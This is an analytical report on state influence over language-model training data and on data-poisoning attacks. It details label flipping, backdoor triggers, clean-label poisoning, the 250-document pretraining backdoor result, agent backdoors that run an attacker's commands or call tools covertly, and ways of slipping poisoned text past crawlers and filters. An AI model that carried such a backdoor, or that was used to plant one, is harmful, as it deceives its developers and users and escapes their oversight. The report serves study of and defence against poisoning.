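Suppose a country's websites carry 1,000 articles about a new dam, 400 of them critical. The government makes editors delete 300 of the critical articles, then has state newspapers publish another 1,300 in the dam's favour. Criticism falls from 40% of the coverage to 5%, although every article still online may be accurate. A developer who then collects the country's web pages will train a model on text that contains little criticism of the dam. Software that removes duplicates would help if the new articles were copies of one another, but it can't restore the 300 that editors deleted.

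In *State media control influences large language models*, Hannah Waight and colleagues argue that something like this already happens. They found text scripted by Chinese officials in a public training dataset, and that chatbots tend to describe governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. They call this "institutional influence", and it can reach models built abroad by companies that the government cannot regulate.

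Waight and colleagues think authoritarian governments are especially well placed to exert influence through training data. Such governments can coordinate what their media publish and crowd out dissent. State outlets also depend less on paying readers, so they often leave their articles free for anyone to collect. Independent newspapers are more likely to charge for access, and some, including The New York Times, have sued to stop AI companies using their work without payment. These newspapers have good commercial reasons, but each one that withdraws its articles leaves state media with a larger share of the remaining text.

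The researchers expect the influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a great deal and repeats its key ideas in consistent wording. It also helps if the language is scarce in training data and used mainly in one country. Turkmenistan's government, for example, faces little competition in Turkmen, whereas a government that publishes in Spanish has to compete with the media of about twenty countries. The method's strategic value is limited because the languages easiest to dominate tend to have few foreign readers.

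A chatbot can make the influence harder to notice. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of Waight's co-authors, says that models "separate the message from the messenger". Someone who reads *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, can take its ownership into account, but someone who reads a chatbot's answer may not know that the wording began there. Official phrases also spread through apps, reposts and ordinary web pages, so a developer who blocked every government site would still collect many of them.

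Waight and colleagues infer that states now have a stronger incentive to use the media to influence AI models. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, they write that they have no evidence of governments deliberately trying to do this in the past, but they expect attempts in the future. The inference is plausible because a government already pays for newspapers to persuade its own citizens, so any effect on AI models costs nothing extra. Unlike someone planting a backdoor, the government also doesn't need to keep a secret or guess which model a rival will use.

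### Data that others cannot get

States can compete for access to factory readings, hospital records or battlefield footage because the owners can refuse to share them, whereas anyone can copy a newspaper's open archive.

In April 2026, Diane Staheli of MIT Lincoln Laboratory told a US congressional commission about one way to win that competition. *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Staheli, 2026) explains that Chinese companies offer open models that are cheap to install and adapt. When factories and warehouses adopt them, the models may gain access to streams of sensor readings. China's strength in manufacturing and its open models would then reinforce each other. However, a factory can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending anything back to the developer, so the argument depends on contracts and connected services as well as on how many factories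 use the models.

Chinese officials also present data as a national asset. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, wrote in *People's Daily* in March 2026 that China produced 41.06 zettabytes of data in 2024 (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes), or 26.67% of the world's total, and called this an abundant source for training AI models (translated in Tracking People's Daily, *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance*, 2026). But a camera filming an empty car park overnight can produce more bytes than the text of several thousand books, and a model would learn very little from the footage. *China's propaganda is already shaping what AI tells the world* (Christian Daily International, 2026), which summarises New York Times reporting, adds that separate companies and government departments hold much of China's data, so its AI laboratories struggle to combine it.

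Countries also fear being shut out. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned in September 2026 that countries ahead in AI could "monopolize" industry standards and build closed systems. He was equally worried about data leaving China, since foreign intelligence agencies could use AI to collect state and commercial secrets.

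A state can gain influence by giving data away as well as by withholding it. The New York Times reported in August 2026 that China wants developers to build models from its data, some of which carries official narratives. The largest collection China has released is WanJuan, from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. Christian Daily International describes WanJuan as explicitly designed to align with "mainstream Chinese values".

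*WanJuanSiLu* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents the laboratory's version for languages with little training data. The laboratory's data platform, OpenDataLab, lists Thai, Russian, Arabic, Korean and Vietnamese in the first release, which has 300 billion tokens. That is about 2% of what the K2 Team used in the main stage of pretraining its largest model, but the Thai portion could be a much larger share of the usable text in Thai. A Thai company that adopted the dataset might save months of work, but an institution in Shanghai would have chosen part of its model's training data. Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council, quoted by Christian Daily International, sees the spread of Chinese data and cheap Chinese models as a form of "technological lock-in".

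The Thai company would still be better protected than the victim of a backdoor, because it would know who supplied the data and could inspect the text, remove parts of it or mix it with other sources.

### The same fear on several sides

Western researchers worry most about Russian and Chinese propaganda. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) concludes that the Pravda network, which has published millions of pieces of Russian propaganda, almost certainly aims to shape language models' answers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, calls this "LLM grooming". *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes a similar warning about state-backed outlets that imitate legitimate media from McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites.

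Chinese writers describe some of the same fears in different terms. "AI poisoning" (*AI投毒*) became familiar through a consumer scandal. The China Media Project recounts that in March 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV had an industry insider invent a smartwatch, the Apollo-9, with "black hole-level battery life". The insider used software sold openly online to publish fake reviews. A popular chatbot was soon recommending the watch, and three days later several were.

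The trade calls this generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means arranging online material so that chatbots will cite it. The speed suggests that the chatbots found the reviews by searching the web, in which case nobody had altered their training data. *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 数据猿, applies the term "AI poisoning" to both retrieval and training, but distinguishes poisoning from honest optimisation, which helps people find real products.

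The term has since taken on a political meaning. The China Media Project traces how officials and state journals came to discuss poisoning alongside attacks by "hostile forces". It also quotes a warning from the Ministry of State Security about models "systematically biased toward Western perspectives".

"Value infiltration" (*价值观渗透*) refers more directly to ideas. Miao lists it with deepfakes and "cognitive manipulation" as a hidden risk of AI, and separately says companies should practise responding to "model poisoning". In *Research on the Issues of Infiltration of Values in Natural Language Processing*, Li, Huang and Gu (2024) argue that values can spread covertly through ChatGPT, partly through the data that people feed it. All three work at China's National University of Defense Technology, and they propose "tit for tat" as one principle for responding. In *生成式人工智能的意识形态隐喻及其具象化风险应对*,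 an article from Zhejiang University on ideology in generative AI, Yang (2025) also treats the construction of training sets as a route for ideological infiltration, and opposes "digital hegemony" by any one power.

These warnings are weak evidence that a foreign government has done anything. Over three years of social media posts, the ministry presented more than 30 everyday situations as channels for infiltration, according to a review described in Lingua Sinica (2026). The China Media Project adds that the Party itself builds political bias into Chinese models, so its complaints about manipulation are selective.

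But the complaint about Western bias has some support outside China. QOSHE's *The 3 AI Problem* (2025) describes research in which GPT, OpenAI's family of models, answered questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. Its answers resembled those of English-speaking Protestant societies and differed from opinions common in the Philippines or Nigeria, a difference that a Filipino user could notice even if nobody planned it.

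### When publishing counts as poisoning

Waight and colleagues call their mechanism "conceptually similar" to data poisoning but say it does not necessarily require intent. NIST's definition requires an adversary. Chinese sources differ on whether intent is necessary. *AI* (Lan 2025), an article in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, defines data poisoning as deliberate manipulation. *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou 2025) reports that the state security ministry includes "biased viewpoints" among the things that pollute training data. The ministry's standard could therefore cover a sincere newspaper column.

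Several activities can change a model's output, and they differ in purpose and openness.

| Activity | Aimed at AI models? | Can a developer see the source? |
|---|---|---|
| A health ministry posts its vaccine schedule on many websites | No | Yes |
| Commercial newspapers print an article scripted by officials | Probably not | Often not |
| A network publishes propaganda in bulk for models to absorb | Yes | Often not |
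| A state laboratory releases a dataset chosen to fit official values | Yes | Yes |
| A saboteur plants a backdoor | Yes | No |

Waight and colleagues examined public health messages about 41 vaccine schedules, and the results suggested that health authorities influence models too. Few people would call that an attack. If influence alone counted as poisoning, every public broadcaster, church and large company would be guilty of it. Propaganda written in bulk for models fits NIST's definition of poisoning much better, provided it gets into the training data. The openly released dataset is harder to classify, but a developer who knowingly adopts it has not been deceived about its origin.

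Intent makes no difference to a chatbot's user, since a slanted answer misleads just as much if nobody planned it. But it matters to the developer, because an adversary adapts. A newspaper that writes only for its human readers has no reason to respond if a company filters it out, while a propaganda network will probably rewrite its pages to get past the filter. Intent also matters to a government deciding whether to retaliate, because punishing a rival for sabotage is very different from punishing it for what its newspapers print.

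Intent can change without leaving any trace. A propaganda ministry that learns its articles influence chatbots might keep publishing the same articles, now partly for that reason. An investigator comparing the pages from before and after would find no difference.

### The objection that all data reflects power

Some critics think it is unfair to single out China. The blog flyingpenguin (2026) argues that Waight and colleagues' criteria apply equally to American narratives in English-language sources. The researchers accept part of this, since they say companies, interest groups and religious denominations could influence models in the same way.

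The objection affects how to read their comparisons. Suppose a chatbot's answer about a leader scores 7 out of 10 for favourability in Chinese and 4 in English. The three-point gap shows that the answers differ, but not which is closer to the truth. Waight and colleagues partly address this by also using Chinese and Spanish as the language of comparison across countries, and the results are consistent. English alone is therefore less likely to explain the pattern, but this doesn't establish what a neutral answer would be.

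Even so, records that reflect power differ in how much criticism they include. English-language text about the Iraq War includes the American government's case for it and many attacks on that case, so a developer who thinks the balance is wrong can give the critics more weight. A developer has much less to work with when a censor has removed the critics. The objection is stronger when it concerns assumptions that both sides of an English-language debate share, because adding more of the same debate would not correct them.

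Training data is also only one source of bias. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026) explains that a model's region of origin affects its training data, the languages it supports and the rules that limit its answers, and that outsiders struggle to separate these influences. For example, the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service reports in *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* that the DeepSeek chatbot conceals key information about Estonia's security and inserts Chinese propaganda. The cause could be the text DeepSeek was trained on or the company's efforts to comply with Chinese law.

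*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) makes the same distinction between biases that models inherit from society and restrictions that a government requires companies to impose. The two can also have opposing effects. An audit of four leading models, *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), found that DeepSeek favours China but also rates some Western leaders highly.

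### Conditions for the argument to hold

The argument about the public record succeeds only if state-controlled text changes the answers of models that people use, even after developers have filtered the data and fine-tuned the model. If the answers change mainly because of rules imposed on companies instead, what matters is who governs the developer, and a foreign ministry could avoid most of the problem by choosing a different chatbot.

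Developers must also be unable or unwilling to correct the slant. Waight and colleagues point out that a company could hide the difference between languages, for instance by translating questions before the model answers them. The answers would then agree across languages but still reflect whichever body of text the model relied on.

The argument that scarce data gives a state an advantage needs a different kind of evidence. It holds only if the data substantially improves a model and rivals cannot buy it, collect their own or manage without it.

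Finally, for this view to hold, influence over supply has to matter more than sabotage. If a chatbot answers a million questions a day about some government, and state media slants one answer in fifty, that makes 20,000 slanted answers a day, though none would cause a military defeat. A government worried about public opinion might reasonably put this ahead of the risk of a backdoor, but an air force that most fears a single failure of its missile-warning system would not.

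## How the main attacks work and how much corrupted data they need

The amount of corrupted data an attack needs determines whether developers can protect themselves by collecting more clean text. More clean text helps if the attacker must corrupt a fixed share of the training data, but not if a fixed number of documents is enough. Experiments published since 2025 suggest that a fixed number is enough for simple backdoors, though the number varies widely between kinds of attack.

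### The attacker's problem

Someone who poisons data can only choose some of the training examples, and has to work out in advance how they will change the model's parameters. In mathematical terms, the attacker tries to

choose P to minimise A(θ(P)), where θ(P) is the value of θ that minimises L(θ; C ∪ P).

- C is the clean data and P is the poison, the set of examples that the attacker adds. C ∪ P means the two sets together.
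- θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters.
- L(θ; C ∪ P) is the training loss, which is the model's total error on all those examples when its parameters are θ.
- θ(P) is therefore the set of parameters that ordinary training produces from the corrupted data.
- A is the attacker's loss. It is low when the finished model does what the attacker wants. It usually rises if the model also fails on ordinary inputs, because such failures would give the attack away.

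The attacker works within limits too, such as a maximum number of examples in P.

The program that tells trucks from tanks by length is simple enough that the attack can be worked out exactly. Its parameters are the two mean lengths, since the mean is the number with the smallest total squared distance from a set of lengths. Suppose the attacker can add one false truck and wants the 9-metre tank to pass as a truck. The threshold, which is halfway between the means, has to rise above 9 metres. The tanks' mean is 10, so the trucks' mean has to rise above 8. The three real trucks add up to 21 metres, so the false one must be longer than 11 metres (4 × 8 − 21). A 12-metre truck would be enough and would look less suspicious than the 15-metre one in the earlier example. Only an attacker who knows the real lengths can work this out.

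The calculation is impractical for a large neural network, because testing each possible P would mean retraining the network. According to *MetaPoison* (2020), methods that worked on simpler programs failed on deep networks, which led researchers in 2017 to conclude that deep networks were more resilient. *MetaPoison* offers an approximation that works on deep networks, but most attacks rely on rules of thumb.

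*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks in terms of two operations, one on an example's input and one on its label. The main methods combine these operations differently.

| Method | Does the attacker change the input? | Does the attacker change the label? | Must the attacker act again once the model is in use? |
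|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | No | Yes | No |
| Backdoor | Yes, by adding a trigger | Usually | Usually |
| Clean-label attack on one target | Yes, slightly | No | No |

An attacker could also delete examples, as a censor does, but Fendley and colleagues note that researchers have hardly studied this.

### Flipped labels and well-placed examples

A contractor who labels pictures of vehicles could mark some tanks as trucks. Training then penalises the model for identifying those tanks correctly, which pushes it toward classifying tanks as trucks. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) point out in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* that the attacker needs direct control over the labels. The attack also tends to reduce accuracy on the affected inputs, which the developer could notice.

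Flipping a label can be less effective than inventing a record. In the vehicle program, relabelling one of the three tanks as a truck raises the threshold to 9 metres at most, which leaves the 9-metre tank exactly on it. Adding an invented 12-metre truck instead raises the threshold to just over 9.1 metres, which puts that tank below it.

Battista Biggio and colleagues applied the same idea to a more capable kind of program in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). A support vector machine separates two classes by drawing the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Only examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it affect its position, so one false example in the right place can shift it.

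To find that place, the attacker starts with a mislabeled example and calculates how moving it slightly would change the program's error on a separate set of examples. The attacker then moves it in the direction that increases the error most and repeats the calculation. According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a single example raised the error rate on handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%. The attacker had to know both the algorithm and its training data in full.

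*A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes how Xiao and Eckert used a similar search to find which existing labels to flip. Both attacks aimed to cause as many errors as possible. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), which builds on the 2012 attack, adds that programs are exposed if they retrain on data collected during use, as a spam filter might.

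Label flipping also works on language models. Developers often ask people which of two answers is better, then train the model to give answers like the preferred ones. Abbas and colleagues describe RankPoison, an attack in which a malicious annotator makes the model's answers longer by reversing some of these choices. Long answers do little harm, but an annotator could try to reward more harmful behavior the same way.

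### Backdoors

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed that a dishonest contractor hired to train a neural network could return one that did very well on the customer's own tests but misbehaved on inputs the contractor chose. They built such a network for handwritten digits and then another for American road signs, which misclassified stop signs that had a sticker on them.

Unlike the researchers in the sticker experiment that Hershkovitz cites, Gu and colleagues put stickers on signs in the training pictures too, and changed those pictures' labels. The sticker always appeared with the false label, so the network could reduce its training error by learning to associate the two. The genuine pictures had no such stickers, so training on them did not correct the association.

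The attacker needs control over both the pictures and their labels, and later has to put a sticker on a real sign. But unlike Biggio and colleagues, the attacker doesn't have to calculate anything about the boundary between classes.

### Clean-label attacks

An attacker can supply pictures that mislead the network even when the developer labels them correctly. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed how to use such pictures to make a network misclassify one chosen image.

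Suppose the target, t, is a particular photograph of a missile launcher, and the attacker wants the network to class it as a lorry. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a lorry, b, and alters it slightly to make a poisoned picture, p, that minimises

‖φ(p) − φ(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖².

Here φ is the list of numbers the network calculates from a picture just before its final decision, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two such lists or two pictures. Making the first term small gives p nearly the same list as the launcher. The second term keeps p looking like the lorry, and β sets how much that resemblance counts.

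A human checker sees a lorry in the poisoned image p and correctly labels it a lorry. Training then adjusts the network's boundary so that p falls among the lorries. The network represents the launcher with almost the same numbers as p, so it usually classifies the launcher as a lorry too.

One poisoned picture was enough when the developer reused an existing network and trained only its final part, a common practice called transfer learning. When the developer trained the whole network, the way it represented pictures changed during training, so it could learn to tell the poisoned picture from the target. Shafahi and colleagues then needed about 50 poisoned pictures, and they blended a faint copy of the target into each one.

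The first attacks of this kind required complete knowledge of the victim's network. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) describes how to make poisoned pictures that also work on networks the attacker has never examined, and *MetaPoison* reports the first success against networks trained from scratch. But these attacks change how the network classifies a specific picture, so an army that wanted to hide a launcher would have to predict how it would look in the enemy's photograph, including the angle, light and background.

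### The 250-document experiment

A language model learns to predict the next token, so each token serves as the label for the text before it. Whoever writes a web page therefore controls both the page's inputs and its labels, and can attempt a backdoor without access to a labelling process.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, often 0.1%. An earlier study of pretraining used the same amount of text for models of every size, so it could not show whether an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* separated the two by varying the amount of text. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion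 and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models. Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A model can't predict which random token will come next, but it can reduce its training error on these documents by spreading probability across many possible tokens after the trigger. It then produces gibberish whenever the trigger appears.

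The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n),

where n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token number i. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

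The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents and succeeded at every model size with 250. The approximate increases below come from Anthropic's published charts of the results.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share with 250 documents | Increase in perplexity near the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
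| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260-billion-token dataset, or about one token in 620,000. If the attack had required 0.1% of the dataset, the attacker would have had to supply about 155,000 documents.

The share of poisoned training data was about 22 times as high for the smallest model as for the largest, yet the backdoor affected the smallest model least. With 500 poisoned documents, all four model sizes ended with similar increases, between 355 and 460.

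### Changing the conditions

Gibberish is an unusually simple behaviour, so the researchers also tried to make a model switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. To save computing time, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a version saved halfway through. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Whatever the share, success rates were similar once the model had been trained on the same number of poisoned examples.

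Training software processes examples in batches and adjusts the model's parameters after each batch. When the researchers packed more poisoned examples into a batch, the attack needed somewhat more of them in total. They suspect that the model needs several adjustments in succession to learn the behaviour, so putting all the examples into one batch would waste most of them.

In another test, the researchers trained Pythia on fully poisoned batches at three points in its training. Each time, the backdoor worked well after about four batches, however much clean text the model had already processed. Each batch contained 1,024 examples, so this took roughly 4,000 poisoned examples rather than 250. The number needed therefore depends on the behaviour and on how the poisoned examples are spread through training, but not much on the amount of clean data.

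The researchers then tested a more dangerous backdoor by poisoning fine-tuning data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. The model still refused most harmful requests when the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar phrase.

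The language-switching attack also worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the company's public fine-tuning service. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to push the success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The share needed fell from at least 5% of the smallest dataset to less than 0.1% of the largest.

The researchers fitted an equation to the Llama results in which dataset size has only a weak effect. The equation estimates the success rate as 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k), where n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. An 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The researchers warn that other equations would fit about as well, so it would be unwise to rely on this one far outside that range.

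The learning rate, which sets how far the software adjusts the parameters at each step, mattered much more. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, dividing it by 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. An outside attacker can't choose the learning rate and probably doesn't know it, so they would have to supply extra examples to be confident the attack would work.

### Why the number can matter more than the share

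In the vehicle program, the share of false data does matter. If the program were trained on 3,000 genuine trucks with a mean length of 7 metres, an attacker would need to add 429 false 15-metre trucks to get the 9-metre tank past it. With 300,000 genuine trucks, the attacker would need 42,858. Every genuine truck pulls the mean back toward 7 metres, so the number of false trucks has to grow in proportion to the number of genuine ones.

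A rare trigger is different because clean text hardly ever contains it. Suppose the program used a separate rule for vehicles with a white stripe, and no genuine vehicle had a stripe. A single false record could then set that rule, however many records of unstriped trucks the developer added. A language model does not separate its rules so neatly, and further training on clean text can weaken a backdoor, but a similar effect may explain why extra clean documents offer so little protection.

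Larger models may also be easier to poison. The researchers note that they can learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution of the corrupted data in their larger datasets. Abbas and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a model with 72 billion parameters learned hidden backdoors much more easily than one with 1.5 billion.

### More complex behaviour

A state would gain little from making a chatbot produce gibberish. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier work found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore their safety rules, and that the number of corrupted documents needed might not stay constant for such behaviour. Experiments published in 2026 support that caution.

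*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested agents, which are models that can act on a computer as well as write text. The researchers tried to make an agent run the attacker's chosen command when it encountered the trigger. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then turned them into agents using clean data.

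One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which a user might type during normal work. The largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 51.9% for the mid-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest. In single attempts, the largest model ran it about half the time. A rare string of symbols was a much weaker trigger, working for only 10.5% of requests in the largest model even with 32 attempts.

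But 0.1% of the data was roughly 500,000 documents. When the researchers used only 250 documents, the backdoor failed completely in all five combinations of model and trigger they tried. This result is the clearest evidence against treating 250 as a general figure.

The two studies differed in several ways, so the agent study doesn't show that the share of poisoned data matters after all. Its documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much poisoned text as the 250 in the gibberish experiment. Length can't be the whole explanation, because in another run 2,500 of the short documents contained slightly more poisoned text than the original 250, and the rare trigger still worked for only 1.4% of requests. The agent study also measured success after the models had become agents, whereas the gibberish experiment tested models straight after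 pretraining, so some of the backdoors could have formed and then faded.

Other results from the agent study are hard to interpret. With the rare trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents produced a 20.8% success rate in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 40 billion tokens, but 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion. The larger amount of clean text may have diluted the poison. The difference could also be chance, since each figure comes from a single run, and otherwise identical runs of the larger model at the 0.1% poisoning rate varied from 3.8% to 20%.

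The content of the documents affected the success rate by more than chance could explain. Documents that stated the attacker's rule as a fact, in ordinary prose, produced the 92.7% success rate, while those that imitated conversations in which an agent obeyed the rule produced 3.2%. The number of poisoned documents therefore means little without a description of their content.

Results vary in fine-tuning experiments too. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoors that make an agent use software tools without the user's knowledge. In 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no backdoor reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when there were so few clean examples that 750 poisoned ones would make up 49% of the data. Success became common with about 1,000 or more. *SilentCall* concludes that the number of poisoned examples matters rather than their share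 of the data, but it varied the number of clean examples only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181.

The clean examples also kept the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. An attacker who supplied too many poisoned examples would probably produce a model that misbehaved even without the trigger.

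By contrast, *MetaBackdoor* (2026) needed 90 poisoned examples for an average success rate of about 91%. Its trigger was the length of the input rather than a particular word. Published figures for fine-tuning range from a few dozen examples to about 1,000, but the studies used different models, behaviours and definitions of success.

### False medical claims

An attacker may want a model to mislead everyone who asks about a subject, without needing a trigger. Alber and colleagues at New York University tested this kind of attack with medical misinformation in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025.

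In an experiment described by TechSpot, researchers chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and used GPT-3.5 to write convincing falsehoods about them. They then made copies of The Pile, a public training dataset, in which these falsehoods replaced 0.5% or 1% of the genuine material on one of the three fields. Models trained on the altered copies repeated more misinformation on the chosen topics and gave more harmful answers about other medical subjects.

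When the researchers reduced the misinformation to 0.001% of all the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. Some of those errors would have occurred anyway, since models trained on clean data also make medical mistakes, but NYU Langone, the university's hospital system, reports a significantly greater risk of harm. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five standard medical tests. A separate program that compared their answers with a database of established medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation.

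Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100 to write. At 500 tokens an article, that is 0.001% of the training tokens, so the estimate depends on the attacker needing a fixed share of the training data. If a fixed number of articles were enough, 40,000 could be far too high.

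However, a fixed share may be the right assumption here. The Pile contains more than 14 million references to the 60 topics, so the false articles compete with honest text on the same subjects, whereas no honest text contained the gibberish trigger.

The same reasoning applies to propaganda. Even if 250 documents can plant a backdoor, 250 articles praising a dam may not change a chatbot's answers about the dam when thousands of other articles discuss it.

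### What would settle the question for the largest models

DeepSeek trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 127 times as many as the largest model in the 250-document experiment. If an attacker had to corrupt the same share of the data, they would need almost 32,000 documents. If the number of documents needed stayed constant, 250 would make up about 0.0000013% of the training text.

For the gibberish backdoor, the published results make the higher figure unlikely. With 6 billion tokens of training data, 100 documents were too few, and with 260 billion, 250 were enough. The number needed therefore grew by less than 2.5 times while the data grew 43-fold. If that number followed a power law and continued to grow no faster than this, poisoning a model trained on 33 trillion tokens would take at most about 800 documents. This estimate is a long extrapolation from small models and does not cover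 harder behaviour.

A developer could learn more from a training run it had already planned by inventing 20 nonsense triggers, pairing each with a different harmless phrase, and adding between 50 and 5,000 documents for each. Because the triggers are separate, one run would show roughly how many documents the model needs to learn an association. Some triggers could call for behaviour that takes several steps, to show how that number rises with difficulty. Testing the model before and after fine-tuning would show whether a missing backdoor had never formed or had faded later. Researchers outside the company could do this more cheaply by resuming the training of a large open model from a saved checkpoint, as the Pythia experiments did.

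Measuring false beliefs would take more runs, because the developer would have to independently vary the numbers of false and honest articles on the same subject and see which change altered the model's answers.

The test documents would also have to pass through the developer's normal filters. Graf and colleagues point out that earlier work on pretraining largely ignored this stage, and a filter that removes unreadable text might well have caught documents full of random tokens. Anthropic thinks getting documents into a dataset was always a greater obstacle for attackers than the number required. If only one poisoned document in a hundred survived filtering, for example, developers would have to collect 25,000 for 250 to remain in the training data.

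## Whether an adversary can get corrupted data into a training set

An attack that needs only 250 documents still fails if none of them reaches the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that hundreds of papers had assumed an attacker could alter a dataset but had not examined how. Researchers have since measured some of the routes. Only a small fraction of the material on the open web gets into training data. Insiders and suppliers can place corrupted data far more reliably, but they first need a position of trust.

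| Route | What the attacker needs | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Open web pages | A website, or one that accepts comments | Crawlers miss many pages, and filters discard most text |
| Wikipedia | The ability to edit an article | Other editors undo bad edits |
| Datasets published as lists of web addresses | Control of an address on the list | Checks that the content is unchanged |
| Labelling contractors | Work as a labeller | Other people's labels for the same examples |
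| Downloaded models | A model that others want to use | Users' tests and their caution about unknown suppliers |
| Outputs of other models | A dataset or model from which developers take examples | Hidden traits often fail to pass on |
| Insiders | A recruit with access to the data | Vetting and access controls |

### Open web pages

Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment left on a random web page would end up in a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4%. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced the real comments with false ones averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through software used to build Dolma 3. The false comment survived text extraction in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a chance of about 0.13%.

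At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 corrupted pages in the dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages would have no comment section, so the attacker would post about 6,300 comments. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting software could do this. But 250 comments of that length contain only about 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents of the gibberish experiment, so they might not be enough to plant a backdoor. The researchers also avoided posting on live websites, where moderators and spam filters would remove some comments.

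Advertisements did not work as a way to insert corrupted text, because they usually load after the page itself and a crawler that saves only the original page does not collect them. Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims, so plain false claims are more likely than gibberish to get through.

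Researchers have also found corrupted pages in training data. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that opponents of AI use against the crawlers that collect this data. One tool, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages. Another, Poison Fountain, serves plausible text and code with deliberate mistakes. The researchers checked eight public addresses disclosed by Reddit users and found that Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents from three of them between January and June 2026, including 495 from Nepenthes and 14 from Poison Fountain. One Nepenthes page from 2025 had also reached FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset.

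The filters did little to separate true material from false. Human checkers found errors in 66.5% of a sample of Poison Fountain's code, yet 93.6% of the code passed the filters designed for StarCoder2, a code-writing model, compared with 95.0% of real code from the public site GitHub. The test assumed that someone would upload the false code to such a site. For Poison Fountain's ordinary text, the pass rate ranged from 0.1% to 50.8% across three sets of filters. Such filters respond mainly to a page's format. In a test with another maze of nonsense pages, removing end-of-paragraph punctuation cut the pass rate from 91.9% to 16.4%.

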